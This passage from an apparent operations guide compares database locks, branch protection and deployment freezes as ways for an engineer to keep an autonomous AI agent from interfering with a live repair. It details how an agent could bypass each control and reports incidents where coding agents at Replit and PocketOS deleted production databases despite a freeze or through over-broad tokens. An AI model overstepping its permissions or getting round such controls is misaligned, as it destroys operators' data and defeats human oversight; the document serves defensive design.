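MongoDB's `fsyncLock`, which is intended for backups, flushes pending changes to disk and blocks further writes. According to MongoDB's *db.fsyncLock() (mongosh method)*, the server counts these locks, and writes resume only after an equal number of unlocks.

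MongoDB counts its locks, which a Kubernetes cordon doesn't do, so an agent could lock and unlock the server for a backup without removing an engineer's lock. But anyone who wants to write to the server again can follow MongoDB's manual and repeat the unlock command until the count reaches 0. MongoDB's *db.fsyncUnlock() (mongosh method)* doesn't require the caller to have placed any of the locks, and the count doesn't record who placed them.

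The agent could also end the protection without unlocking anything. MongoDB usually runs as a group of servers, with one primary that accepts writes. If the primary goes down, the others elect a new primary, which isn't locked. Restarting the database, one of the agent's usual remedies, could therefore allow writes again. The old primary would still be locked when it came back.

A team could use a custom role to let the agent lock a MongoDB server but not unlock it. MongoDB's *Privilege Actions* lists `fsync` and `unlock` as separate permissions, whereas Kubernetes controls cordoning and uncordoning with one permission. MongoDB's standard roles don't separate locking from unlocking. According to ObjectRocket's *MongoDB Authorization Model*, hostManager includes both permissions, and clusterAdmin inherits them.

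`fsyncLock` also blocks the engineer, so it is useful only while the engineer is examining the data. The newer `setUserWriteBlockMode` command is better suited to the repair itself. According to MongoDB's *setUserWriteBlockMode (database command)*, the command blocks writes to the whole cluster except from users with the `bypassWriteBlockingMode` privilege. Turning the block on or off requires a different privilege, and the engineer could have both without the agent having either.

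The command accepts a reason only from a fixed list: unspecified, a migration between clusters, or a disk that is too full. The engineer can't enter a name or a specific reason such as "repairing order records". An agent blocked by this mode would receive the error "User writes blocked" and might well mistake the block for the fault it was supposed to fix.

The table compares the main modes. "Records who set it" covers only information stored with the mode, because a separately configured audit log might identify the person in any of these systems.

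| Mode | Who can still write | Who can switch it off | Records who set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL session default | Anyone with write permission who overrides it | Any user, for their own session | No |
| PostgreSQL standby | No client | Anyone able to promote the standby | No |
| PostgreSQL login without write permission | Other accounts that have permission | The table's owner or a superuser | No |
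| MySQL `read_only` | Exempt administrators | Accounts with SYSTEM_VARIABLES_ADMIN or SUPER | Yes, since version 8.0 |
| MySQL `super_read_only` | No ordinary client | Accounts with SYSTEM_VARIABLES_ADMIN or SUPER | Yes, since version 8.0 |
| SQL Server READ_ONLY | Nobody | Anyone with ALTER permission on the database | No |
| SQL Server RESTRICTED_USER | Members of three powerful roles | Anyone with ALTER permission on the database | No |
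| Oracle restricted session | Users with the RESTRICTED SESSION privilege and anyone already connected | Anyone with the ALTER SYSTEM privilege | No |
| MongoDB `fsyncLock` | Nobody on the locked server | Anyone with the `unlock` privilege | No, only a count |
| MongoDB write block | Users with the bypass privilege | Anyone with the `setUserWriteBlockMode` privilege | No, only a reason from a fixed list |

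Most of these modes are mandatory locks, because the server enforces them on every connection or write. None is a personal lock, because any account with the required permissions can switch the mode off, regardless of which account switched it on.

### Single-user mode

SQL Server's SINGLE_USER mode comes closest to shutting everyone else out, because it allows only one connection to the database at a time. According to Microsoft's *Set a database to single-user mode*, turning it on from the graphical console closes all other connections after a warning. While the engineer stays connected, the agent can't connect to that database, even as an administrator.

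Single-user mode is also fairly hard to remove while the engineer is connected, because SQL Server doesn't let another user change the database's options until that session ends. An agent with server administrator permissions could end the session, but that would be more conspicuous than clearing a flag that looks stale.

However, SQL Server's single-user mode allows one connection from any user, not just the engineer who set it. *How To*, a help page from the software company Ginesys, explains that the mode continues after the person who set it logs off, and that one different user can then connect. Suppose the engineer restarts the server at 2:30 pm and loses the connection. The agent's health check, which tries to connect every ten seconds, gets in first. SQL Server then refuses the engineer, and the database stays in single-user mode with the agent as its one user.

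To recover, the engineer would have to end the agent's session and reconnect before the agent tries to connect again. Stopping the health check before the restart would be wiser.

SQL Server's own background work can also take the only connection allowed. Ginesys warns people to turn off the setting that updates statistics in the background, because its thread uses a connection. Microsoft's graphical console can cause the same problem for the engineer, because it may open a separate connection for each window. A second window can then fail because the first already has the only connection.

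PostgreSQL's "single-user mode" works differently. An administrator stops the server and starts one PostgreSQL process from the machine's command line. That process doesn't accept network connections, and a lock file stops another PostgreSQL server from starting on the same data. A remote agent can't connect even with the superuser's password, and a dropped network connection doesn't free a place for it to take. But the shop's application can't read the database either, and an agent with administrator access to the machine could stop the process. This mode is reasonable for repairing severe damage but excessive for correcting some order records.

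### Read-only connectors for AI agents

Some MCP servers for databases have a read-only option, which can work in two ways.

A connector between an AI agent and a database can run each of the agent's queries inside a read-only transaction, which it then rolls back. An early example server for PostgreSQL, published alongside the Model Context Protocol (MCP), did this. PostgreSQL refuses ordinary writes inside such a transaction, but the connector may have logged in with an account that can write. The protection then depends on the query staying inside that transaction, and security researchers have published a case in which a crafted query could get out.

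A read-only transaction wrapper blocks only the operations PostgreSQL classifies as writes. Some administrative functions, such as the one that ends another user's session, still work inside it if the account has permission. An agent using a superuser login could disconnect the engineer without changing any rows.

The other way is to give the connector a login that lacks write permission. Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, has a read-only option in its MCP server that runs the agent's SQL as a read-only PostgreSQL user, so the database rejects any write, however the agent phrases the query. The option also disables tools that could change the project in other ways, including one that restores it. That matters in the running example, where the agent might try to restore last night's backup.

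PostgreSQL functions can run with their owner's permissions, so a read-only login might still change a table by calling one. The team should check which functions the login can run and try a harmless write through the agent's connector.

In either design, the option covers only that connector, so an agent with another way to log in can bypass it. An operations agent normally needs to make changes, so someone has to turn the option on for the repair and off afterwards. If the setting is in a file that the agent can edit, the agent can turn it off.

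### Maintenance pages

An application's maintenance mode usually stops visitors' requests before they reach the database. The web server or the application responds with a page such as "Back soon" instead. During a repair, this prevents customers from placing orders while the tables are only partly corrected.

An agent can still log in to the database while a maintenance page is up, because the database doesn't check for the page. Scheduled jobs and background workers can also log in unless someone stops them. Maintenance mode at the hosting company Heroku, for example, blocks web traffic to an application but leaves its other processes running.

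Some maintenance modes also expire automatically. WordPress shows a maintenance page when it finds a file named `.maintenance`, but by default it ignores the file once the timestamp inside is ten minutes old. This prevents a failed update from keeping a site closed, but it can also reopen the site during a database repair, since few repairs finish in ten minutes.

A maintenance page can draw an agent's attention because web servers often send the page with status code 503, "service unavailable", which a monitoring system may report as an outage. The engineer should therefore silence the alert or tell the agent about the repair, but should not rely on either as a lock. In 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite a declared freeze on changes.

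### The PocketOS deletion

A database's read-only or maintenance mode can't stop someone from deleting the disk that holds its data. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database this way on 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane), the company's founder says that Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its volume-level backups with one API call to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took about nine seconds, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

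In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane explains why the damage spread so far. The agent had been working in staging, but Railway's command-line tokens had broad permissions that let it reach production. Railway's API deleted the volume, a disk that the hosting provider attaches to a server, without asking for confirmation. This also deleted the backups, which were on the same volume.

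Crane blamed these arrangements more than the model's decision. He was an angry customer writing the day after the loss, and Railway might describe its part differently. PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand. According to Leib, Crane and Railway later said the data had been restored.

No database mode would have stopped the deletion, because the request went to Railway and the database had no write to refuse.

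Read-only mode would leave the same gap for the engineer repairing the shop's database. A MySQL server in `read_only` mode, with only the engineer exempt, would block the agent's changes to the order tables. But the agent could still use its cloud administrator credentials to delete or restart the server through the cloud provider. The deletion protection that Grigorev turned on at AWS would prevent the deletion until someone switched the protection off, but it wouldn't prevent a restart.

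## Branch protection and locked branches

Database modes and node cordons act on running systems. Branch protection acts earlier, on the code from which a team builds its deployments.

Most teams keep their code in Git, which records each change as a commit. A repository contains the code and its history, and a branch is a named line of commits within it. People and programs commit to their own copies, then push them to a shared repository on a host such as GitHub or GitLab. Suppose the shop's deployment pipeline builds and deploys whatever is on a branch called main. The team can protect main to control which changes enter it, and therefore what the pipeline deploys next.

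The engineer has good reason to close main during the database repair. A pull request merged at 2:20 pm could contain a migration (a script that changes the database's tables) or a version of the application that starts writing orders again. The agent might merge such a pull request because it looks like a fix for the missing orders.

### Branch protection rules on GitHub

GitHub has two overlapping systems, branch protection rules and the newer rulesets. A branch protection rule covers one branch or every branch that matches a name pattern. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, each rule prevents people from deleting the branch or force-pushing to it (overwriting its history) unless an administrator allows this. The other restrictions are optional.

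One option requires changes to arrive through a pull request approved by a set number of reviewers with write permission. This improves the quality of changes, but it doesn't reserve the branch for anyone. A colleague who hasn't heard about the repair could approve the agent's migration because the code is fine.

The engineer could block a particular pull request by reviewing it and requesting changes. If the engineer is an administrator, GitHub requires their approval before anyone can merge it. However, if the engineer is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the review, unless the team has restricted who may do so. The agent could also open another pull request.

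A rule can also require status checks, such as automated tests, to pass before a merge. Any person or program with write permission can set the status of any check, so an agent could mark its own change as passing. An administrator can prevent this by requiring the result to come from a specific app.

The "Lock branch" option makes the branch read-only, so it is the obvious choice for the repair. By default, though, a rule doesn't restrict repository administrators or people whose custom role lets them bypass branch protections, so an agent with administrator access could still push to the locked branch. Turning on "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" applies the restrictions to administrators too, but the engineer would then also have to unlock the branch to merge a code fix.

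Only one branch protection rule applies to a branch at a time. According to GitHub's *Managing a branch protection rule*, a rule for an exact branch name takes priority over a rule for a pattern, and GitHub suggests using this to make exceptions. If the engineer locked every branch whose name starts with "release", an administrator could open one of them by adding a looser rule for that branch. The original lock would still be on the list of rules and look intact.

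### Rulesets and the bypass list

Rulesets are better suited to a temporary lock. GitHub's *About rulesets* says that several can apply to the same branch, alongside any branch protection rule, and that the most restrictive version of each requirement applies. The engineer can add a ruleset for the repair and delete it afterwards without changing the team's permanent rules. If a colleague adds a second ruleset, deleting either one leaves the other in force, as with the separate taints on node-7.

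The most useful rule for the repair is "Restrict updates", which allows pushes only from users with bypass permission, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*. Each ruleset has its own bypass list, which can contain roles, teams, GitHub Apps (accounts for programs) and, since May 2026, individual users (GitHub, 2026). The engineer can now create a ruleset whose bypass list contains only their own account, which lets them push to main while blocking the agent.

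Rulesets apply to administrators unless they are on the bypass list, whereas branch protection rules exempt administrators by default. Administrators can still edit the bypass list, or disable or delete the ruleset.

An ordinary bypass entry allows direct pushes. GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository* describes a narrower setting that requires the person or program to open a pull request before bypassing the rules, which leaves a clearer record. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) introduced an "exempt" setting that silently skips enforcement, which GitHub recommends for trusted automation that makes many changes. An agent with this exemption could push to a locked branch without the prominent audit signals that an ordinary bypass produces.

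Some teams have already put automated accounts on their bypass lists. Mintlify, which makes documentation software, tells customers to add its app to the bypass list of every ruleset covering their deployment branch if they want it to merge changes without review. If any ruleset leaves it out, the app can open a pull request but can't merge it. An engineer can therefore lock out programs that bypass all the older rulesets by adding a new one with only the engineer on its bypass list.

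### GitLab's protected branches

GitLab's *Protected branches* describes a similar system. GitLab protects a repository's default branch automatically, and the team chooses who may merge into it and who may push to it directly. Setting both permissions to "No one" closes the branch. GitLab's documentation is inconsistent about whether an unset push permission blocks direct pushes, so the engineer should choose "No one" explicitly.

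When several GitLab rules match a branch, the most permissive one applies for most settings, so an older, looser rule can override a new lock. This can't happen with GitHub's rulesets. The engineer would need to check every rule that matches `main`, including rules that use patterns.

By default, anyone with GitLab's Maintainer or Owner role can unprotect a branch. On paid plans, a team can limit this permission to named users, though only through the API. People who can't unprotect the branch can't change its protection settings either.

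If the engineer is the only named user, the branch has something very close to a personal lock. An agent with the Maintainer role could not push to main or remove the rule that blocked it. GitLab warns teams to always leave at least one user or group with the permission, because otherwise they could lock the settings permanently. A team using this for a repair should probably name a second person in case the engineer falls ill.

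### The result depends on the agent's account

GitHub and GitLab check every push on their own servers, whichever program sends it, so branch protection is a mandatory lock on changes to the branch. On GitHub, a protection rule belongs to the repository, so its creator has no special right to keep it in place.

In every row of the table, the engineer has created a GitHub ruleset that restricts updates to main. Only the engineer's account is on the bypass list, except in the second row.

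| Account the agent uses | Can it push to main? | Can it remove the ruleset? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own app or bot account with write permission | No | No |
| The same account, after someone adds it to the bypass list | Yes | No |
| A repository administrator's account | Not until it changes the ruleset | Yes |
| The engineer's account | Yes | Yes, if the engineer is an administrator |

The first row is a good result because the agent can keep working and propose changes on other branches, while main stays closed until a person reopens it. An agent using the token of a maintainer (someone who looks after the repository) is usually in the third row, because maintainers often have administrator permission.

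A token can have fewer permissions than its owner. On GitHub, a fine-grained token, one with individually chosen permissions, can create a ruleset only if it has write access to repository administration. A team could leave this permission out of the agent's token even if the token belongs to an administrator. But as with workspace locks, it's better to give the agent its own account.

An agent with broad cloud credentials may have only modest permissions on GitHub, because the two systems have separate accounts. This gives branch protection an advantage over Terraform's S3 lock, which anyone with ordinary Terraform permissions can delete.

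A team can set the ruleset at the organisation level instead of in the repository. GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository* says that nobody can edit an organisation-level ruleset from the repository's settings, so an agent that administers only that repository can't remove it. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, repository administrators can exempt an automated account from the repository-level code-scanning ruleset themselves, but they have to file a support ticket for an exemption from the organisation-level one. But with an organisation-level ruleset, the engineer may also need to ask someone else to lock and unlock the branch.

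GitHub's documentation describes no time limit on these rules, so the lock should last until someone changes it, though automation could still undo it. If the team manages its repository settings with Terraform and the engineer locks main by editing a rule tracked in the Terraform state, the next apply would probably unlock the branch. It would not change a separate ruleset that isn't in the state.

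A ruleset also has a name, so the engineer could call it "Order repair in progress, ask before changing" and add a username. Anyone with read access to the repository, including the agent, can view active rulesets. A branch protection rule is harder for an agent to investigate because a fine-grained token needs read access to repository administration to retrieve it, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for protected branches*.

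To test the lock, the engineer should try to push a harmless commit from the agent's account. The engineer should do this before starting the repair, because if the lock fails, the commit will land on main and the pipeline may deploy it.

### GitHub's limits on its own coding agent

Copilot cloud agent (formerly Copilot coding agent), GitHub's background coding agent, has tighter limits than an ordinary account with write permission, even without a locked branch. According to GitHub, it can push to only one branch, which is either the branch of an existing pull request where someone has asked for its help or a new branch whose name starts with `copilot/`. It must follow the repository's branch protections and required checks, and it cannot approve or merge a pull request.

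GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that if someone asks Copilot for a change, their approval of it doesn't count towards the required number. Without this rule, one person could have Copilot write a change and approve it alone. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* says that Copilot can access only the repository it's working in.

These limits come from the Copilot service, so they don't apply to another company's agent that logs in with a write token. The shop's operations agent would have only the limits the team set up.

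GitHub has also relaxed some restrictions on Copilot. The agent originally couldn't sign its commits, so a rule requiring signed commits blocked it from the repository entirely. GitHub announced in *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) that administrators could exempt the agent from selected rulesets, and in *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) that it could now meet the signing requirement. Any team that had relied on that requirement to exclude Copilot would have lost its protection in April 2026 without changing a setting. A rule that names who may push is more dependable than one that excludes an agent only because it can't yet meet a requirement.

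Required reviews don't always have to come from people either. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a preview feature of Copilot code review, a separate Copilot product. The feature is off by default, but an administrator can let Copilot's approvals count towards the required number and limit them to certain files. If a repository requires one approval and the feature is on, an operations agent with write permission could perhaps open a pull request, get Copilot's approval and merge the change without any person reading it.

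### What a locked branch misses

Closing main stops new changes from entering it, but the pipeline can still deploy the code already there. If the agent reruns yesterday's deployment job, the application may restart and begin writing to the order tables. GitLab partly prevents this, because only users who are allowed to push to or merge into a protected branch can run its pipelines. On GitHub, the engineer would need a separate control on deployments, such as a protected deployment environment or a freeze.

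Other branches can also lead to production. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs workflows defined by files in the repository, and these workflows may have access to passwords and tokens. An agent might be able to change a workflow on an unlocked branch and have it run with the pipeline's credentials. GitHub reduces this risk for Copilot by requiring a person to approve its workflows before they run, but administrators can remove that step (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Some teams deploy from tags, which are labels on particular commits, and tags need their own rules.

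An agent with cloud or cluster credentials doesn't need the shared repository. It can call the hosting provider directly, as the agent did at PocketOS, or run Terraform from a local copy of the code. In both cases, GitHub receives no push that it could reject.

Locking main also doesn't stop a deployment tool that keeps production matching the branch from reversing a setting the engineer has changed by hand.

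The lock also isn't visible in the database. The engineer makes the corrections by typing commands into a live system, so they don't appear in the repository as commits or an open pull request. An agent responding to the alert about missing orders would probably start with the database and its logs. It might never open GitHub, where the engineer named the ruleset to show that a repair is in progress.

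## Deployment freezes and sync windows

Locking the main branch doesn't stop the pipeline from redeploying code that is already there. To stop deployments, a team can declare a change freeze, a period in which nobody changes a system except, usually, to make urgent fixes. Most freezes protect a busy or thinly staffed period. BMC's *Creating and managing change freeze schedules* gives major holidays and year-end accounting as examples. GitLab's *Production Change Lock* describes a freeze closer to what the engineer needs. GitLab's internal deployment platform can freeze a single service, for example to stop automation from overwriting a manual rollback.

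A team can announce a freeze by email or in a shared calendar. It can also publish the freeze in a form that programs can read, such as a variable or a calendar, and leave each pipeline to check it. Or it can set the deployment tool to block deployments.

An announced freeze is like a tag in lockout/tagout, because it warns against changes but doesn't block them. The freeze that Replit's agent ignored was a tag in this sense. AWS says that central teams using ordinary calendars and email could not prevent accidental changes and had to rely on everyone else to comply. A freeze signal is an advisory lock, which works only if people and software check it and comply. If the deployment tool refuses to deploy during a freeze, the lock is mandatory, but only for deployments that go through that tool.

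### GitLab's freeze is a variable

GitLab's *Releases* explains that a maintainer sets a freeze by entering a start and an end in cron format, a compact notation for recurring times. When a job runs during the freeze, GitLab creates a variable named `CI_DEPLOY_FREEZE` but does not block the job. The team has to make each deployment job check for the variable, usually by including a shared template that makes the job fail if the variable exists. An older deployment job without this check will still deploy during the freeze.

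GitLab deliberately made deploy freezes opt-in. Its design proposal, *Set a deploy freeze in the UI*, explains that jobs won't respect a freeze until someone edits the pipeline file. But GitLab's *Deployment safety* says that during a freeze "no deployment can be executed", which is true only of jobs that test for a freeze. An engineer who had read only that page could reasonably believe that a freeze blocked all deployments to production.

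The test can also fail. In a feedback report filed under GitLab's *Docs*, a user described a documented test that treated the variable as empty during a freeze. GitLab's current template also checks the variable in the job's own commands, which should be more reliable, but the engineer should still run a harmless deployment job to confirm that the freeze works.

According to GitLab's *Freeze Periods API*, anyone with the Reporter role or higher can look up freeze periods, and Maintainers can edit or delete them. An agent with any of these roles can therefore easily check for a freeze. An agent that can push code could also remove the freeze check from the pipeline file, although the change would appear in the commit history. GitLab suggests keeping the file in a separate repository with tighter permissions.

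Cron format has no year field, so a freeze that an engineer sets for one evening in March will return every March until someone deletes it.

### Argo CD's sync windows

Argo CD is an open-source tool that keeps a Kubernetes cluster consistent with the configuration files in a Git repository. Applying the files to the cluster is called a sync. Argo CD can sync automatically when the files change, or a person or program can start a sync manually.

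Argo CD's *Sync Windows* describes scheduled periods that allow or deny syncs. Argo CD can sync an application at any time if no window applies to it. If the application has allow windows, syncs work only while one is active. An active deny window blocks syncs even if an allow window is also active. Argo CD checks the windows itself, so nobody has to add a test to each application.

Each sync window has a setting that allows manual syncs. Puzzle's training exercise *Sync Windows* creates a 12-hour deny window without mentioning this setting, and Argo CD lists the setting as disabled. Anyone who can edit the window can enable manual syncs with one command.

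A window can select applications by name, namespace (a named division of a cluster) or cluster, and by default Argo CD applies it to any application that matches at least one of these. If the engineer enters both the order service's name and the production namespace, the window freezes every application in that namespace. Every window in the documentation's sample list uses UTC, so if a shop in Amsterdam didn't set its own time zone, a freeze set for 18:00 would probably start at 19:00 local time in winter and 20:00 in summer.

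Argo CD stores the windows in the settings of a project, its term for a group of applications, so anyone who can change those settings can edit the windows. Red Hat's feature request *Sync Windows as Standalone CRDs in OpenShift GitOps/ArgoCD* describes one customer's complaint that window edits had no version history and that it was very difficult to find out who had made them. A team that keeps the project settings in Git would have a history of the edits made there, but not of edits made directly in Argo CD.

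### An agent at 22:00

Suppose the shop has a nightly deny window from 18:00 to 06:00, with manual syncs disabled, and the engineer is repairing the order records in the evening. Before 18:00, the engineer turned off order-writing in the order service's configuration files, and Argo CD applied the change. At 22:00, a colleague who hasn't heard about the repair asks the operations agent to fix the order service, which is failing its health checks. The agent works out that turning order-writing back on would fix it.

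The result depends on how the agent makes the change. The table applies when Argo CD syncs automatically and its self-heal setting, which reverses changes made directly in the cluster, is on.

| Route | At 22:00 | At 06:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic sync: the agent merges the change into Git | Argo CD reports that the service doesn't match Git but leaves it alone | Argo CD applies the change |
| Manual sync: the agent merges the change and asks Argo CD to sync | Argo CD refuses | Argo CD applies the change automatically |
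| Direct command: the agent changes the service in the cluster | Kubernetes applies the change immediately | Argo CD probably reverses it |

The automatic route protects the engineer only until 06:00. If the repair isn't finished by then, the service will start writing orders to half-corrected tables without anyone triggering it, possibly hours after the agent has finished its task. Locking main as well would have prevented the merge.

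A manual sync at 22:00 would succeed if the window allowed manual syncs. Many teams will want to allow them so that an on-call engineer can deploy a fix at night. But Argo CD applies this setting to the window, so the agent could also sync manually if its account has permission to sync.

The direct command bypasses the window because Kubernetes doesn't check Argo CD's schedule. An agent with cluster-administrator credentials could easily try this after Argo CD refused a sync. mkdev's tutorial *Argo CD Self-Heal, Sync Windows and Diffing* shows a direct edit cutting an application from three copies to two. Argo CD reported the difference almost instantly but left the edit in place. It restored the third copy only after automatic sync and self-heal were both on.

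Argo CD's documentation says that sync windows affect automated syncs. Self-heal works through an automated sync, so a deny window should delay it too, although the documentation doesn't discuss this case. The freeze would then keep the agent's change in place for eight hours, when Argo CD would otherwise have turned order-writing off again soon after 22:00.

An agent that can edit the project can also change the sync window itself. In the same tutorial, the author merged a change outside the permitted hours, and Argo CD held it back until the author altered the window to include the current time, then applied it.

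### Harness and Octopus Deploy

Harness and Octopus Deploy are commercial deployment tools that enforce freezes on their own servers. Both let some users deploy during a freeze.

Harness' *Freeze deployments* describes separate permissions for managing and overriding freezes. Someone with the Manage permission can add, edit or delete a freeze, while someone with Override can deploy during it. Account administrators can always bypass a freeze. An agent with its own account and neither permission can't start a frozen deployment through the web page or the API, and Harness also rejects automatic triggers. But a custom webhook, a web request from another program, can start a pipeline during a freeze if its API key has the Override permission. Harness also exempts one type of pipeline that deploys by opening pull requests.

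When a user with Override starts a pipeline in the web interface, Harness usually warns that a freeze is active and that the pipeline will run anyway. An agent using the API may not receive this warning. Harness doesn't specify in its freeze documentation whether it records the override.

When a freeze starts, Harness lets a running pipeline finish its current stage, then aborts it. If a stage fails during the freeze, Harness by default blocks the automatic rollback, which can leave a deployment half-finished until the freeze ends or someone with override permission steps in. The engineer should therefore check for running pipelines before starting the repair.

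*Manage Freeze Windows*, a set of instructions for AI agents that a third-party directory credits to Harness, covers creating, disabling and deleting deployment freezes. The instructions would be convenient for scheduling a holiday freeze, but an agent with enough permission to schedule one could also remove a freeze set by an engineer.

Octopus Deploy's *Deployment freezes* describes freezes that can cover many projects. Creating, editing or overriding one requires permissions for the projects and environments involved, plus the DeploymentFreezeAdminister permission, which three administrative roles include. Octopus Deploy added freezes for single projects in 2025. According to its *Project deployment freezes*, these require only a permission to edit the project that covers the frozen environment. An agent that maintains the project's deployment settings may well have that permission, so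 a multi-project freeze would protect the engineer better, but it is available only to enterprise customers.

Octopus requires a written reason to override a freeze. This is useful if someone reviews the reasons later, but an agent could truthfully enter "restoring the order service" and continue. The override exempts only that deployment from the freeze.

Octopus also exempts machine triggers, which deploy to a server when it joins the group. This keeps new servers up to date when a team adds capacity. If the agent responded to the alert by adding a server for the order service, Octopus could deploy the latest release to it during the freeze, and the new copy might start writing orders.

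### GitHub deployment environments

GitHub can hold a deployment until certain conditions are met, but it has no built-in freeze calendar. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes named deployment targets, such as "production", called environments. Each can have protection rules that must pass before a job can use it. One rule is a wait timer of up to 30 days. The timer starts when each job does, so it delays every deployment instead of closing production between set hours. A team can connect an outside calendar through a custom rule, but custom rules are still in public preview.

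Required reviewers are more useful for the repair. A team can list up to six people or groups, and one of them has to approve each job. If the engineer is the only person listed, every deployment to production waits for the engineer's approval. This is closer to a personal lock than a freeze is, because the deployment depends on a person's decision rather than the time. GitHub also withholds the environment's secrets, such as a production password, until a reviewer approves the job.

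By default, though, administrators can bypass the rules. GitHub (2023) introduced this as a "break glass" feature. A team can turn the bypass off, but an agent with administrator permission could probably turn it on again. The environment documentation doesn't specify whether GitHub records a bypass. The rules also apply only to jobs that name the environment, so a job with production credentials from elsewhere can avoid the rules.

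### AWS Change Calendar

AWS Systems Manager, Amazon's set of tools for operating servers, includes Change Calendar, which offers two types of calendar. One is open except during the events added to it, and the other is closed except during its events. A program can check whether a calendar is open now or will be open at a later time.

The calendar doesn't block changes by itself. Automation, the Systems Manager tool that runs scripted procedures called runbooks, doesn't check a calendar by default. AWS's *Adding Change Calendar dependencies to Automation runbooks* explains how a team can add a checking step to each runbook. AWS's *Implement change controls for Automation* (2026) describes a stronger option, an account-wide setting that limits all automations to the times the calendar allows. Suspending deployment pipelines takes more work. In a solution AWS published, the team creates a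 runbook, two sets of permissions and a rule that detects when the calendar closes.

With the account-wide setting on, the agent couldn't use Automation to restart the shop's database during the freeze. It could still send the restart request directly to the database service, because the setting covers only automations.

AWS's *Setting up Change Calendar* says that administrators have full access to Change Calendar, so the agent in the running example would have it too. But a calendar shared from another AWS account is read-only. A team could therefore keep the calendar in an account where the agent has no credentials, so that the agent couldn't edit it. As an administrator, the agent might still be able to turn off the setting that makes Automation follow the calendar.

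AWS has a more formal system, Change Manager, in which people approve changes before they run. A change during a closed period needs approval from change-freeze approvers, while an emergency change needs only the usual approvals. AWS records why someone requested a change, who approved it and how it was carried out. AWS closed Change Manager to new customers in November 2025.

| Tool | Where the freeze takes effect | Who can change it | Record of an override |
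|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab deploy freeze | In each job that tests the variable | Maintainers | A commit, if someone removes the test |
| Argo CD sync window | In Argo CD, on each sync | Anyone who can edit the project | A customer reports no history of window edits |
| Harness freeze | On Harness' server | Users with Manage permission | Not specified in the freeze documentation |
| Octopus Deploy freeze | On Octopus' server | Users with the freeze or project-edit permission | A written reason |
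| GitHub environment | On GitHub, before the job starts | Repository administrators | Not specified in the environment documentation |
| AWS Change Calendar | In automations, if the team sets this up | Administrators and others with permission | Requester and approver, for changes made through Change Manager |

### Why a freeze is not a personal lock

Unlike a personal lock, which is tied to its holder, a freeze is tied to a schedule and a scope. The engineer may create a freeze, but the tool cannot detect whether the engineer is still working, so the freeze ends at 06:00 as scheduled, whether or not the tables are correct.

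The engineer could set a much later end time and remove the freeze by hand when the repair is finished. The freeze is then less likely to expire too early, but anyone with the right permission can still shorten or delete it. If the engineer forgets to remove it, it becomes a stale lock.

Editing a shared schedule can also lift someone else's freeze by accident. AWS's *Updating a change calendar* warns about switching a calendar from open by default to closed by default. Events that used to block changes then mark the only times when changes are allowed. If an engineer had added a two-hour event to protect a repair, the switch would allow changes during those two hours.

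Adding a separate freeze for the repair is safer than editing a shared schedule. GitLab and Argo CD allow separate freezes, much as GitHub allows several rulesets on one branch. Harness and Octopus let the engineer name the freeze "Order repair, ask before overriding", but GitLab's form has fields only for the start, end and time zone. An agent that looked up the GitLab freeze would not see why it was set or that anyone was working.

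### Whether freezes reduce failures

A limited search found no published study comparing failure rates with and without deployment freezes. The closest well-known evidence is about change approval and comes from DORA, a software delivery research programme that is now part of Google.

*Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) drew on about 23,000 survey responses collected over four years and found that teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board took longer to deliver changes, deployed less often and restored service more slowly. External approval did not correlate with the share of changes that failed. DORA's 2019 report, with about a thousand new respondents, found that organisations with such approval processes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. It found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

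These are correlations in what people reported about their own teams, and some organisations may have added approvals because their changes kept failing. A freeze also differs from an approval board because it postpones changes without anyone judging them. DORA's results are a reason to doubt that more control always means fewer failures, but they don't measure freezes.

Such a study would be hard to do well because a freeze may only postpone failures. Suppose a shop deploys ten changes a day and one in 20 fails. It should expect two or three failures in a five-day week. A week's freeze prevents all of them that week, but if the 50 postponed changes go out later with the same failure rate, the shop should expect just as many failures then. A study that counted failures only during the freeze would miss these later ones. Postponing failures may still be worthwhile, because a failed deployment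 costs a shop much less in a quiet week in January than just before Christmas.

The main argument against freezes is that they could make later failures worse. Teams may rush changes out before the freeze starts, and a backlog builds up while it lasts. If 50 changes then go out together, it is harder to find the one that broke something. The software company Atlassian lets customers pause changes to its cloud products, and releases the delayed changes as soon as the freeze ends. It doesn't pause critical updates such as security fixes, which avoids another common objection, that a freeze can delay the repairs a system most needs.

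These objections are much weaker for a freeze that covers one service for an evening. Few changes will be waiting when it ends, and the engineer's purpose is to avoid a collision with one repair, whatever the effect on the shop's yearly failure rate. The agent's 22:00 change would still be among those waiting, so the engineer should review them before lifting the freeze, or before 06:00 if the freeze ends by itself.

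## Maintenance flags, annotations and change tickets

A freeze that a deployment tool enforces at least stops that tool. Many maintenance records, such as a note on a Kubernetes object, a status field, a ticket or an entry in the on-call schedule, don't block anything. In the machine rule's terms, these are tags. They show that work is under way, but the reader has to decide whether to hold off.

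### Notes nobody reads, and flags with one reader

Anyone who can edit a Kubernetes object can add annotations to it. The engineer could add `example.com/repair` to node-7 with the value "correcting order records". Kubernetes would store the text but behave as before, because none of its components use that annotation. A comment on a PostgreSQL database or a pinned message in the team's chat would also record the repair without changing how the software behaves.

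Some flags do have software that checks them, usually a single controller. Cluster API, which creates and manages Kubernetes clusters, has an annotation called `cluster.x-k8s.io/paused`. According to Cluster API's *Supported Labels*, its controllers must check for the annotation and leave the object alone if they find it. Azimuth's *Maintenance*, a guide for cloud platform operators, recommends the annotation for planned outages, when status reports will be wrong for a while and the automation would otherwise try to repair faults that aren't there. The engineer is worried that the agent will attempt similar unneeded repairs.

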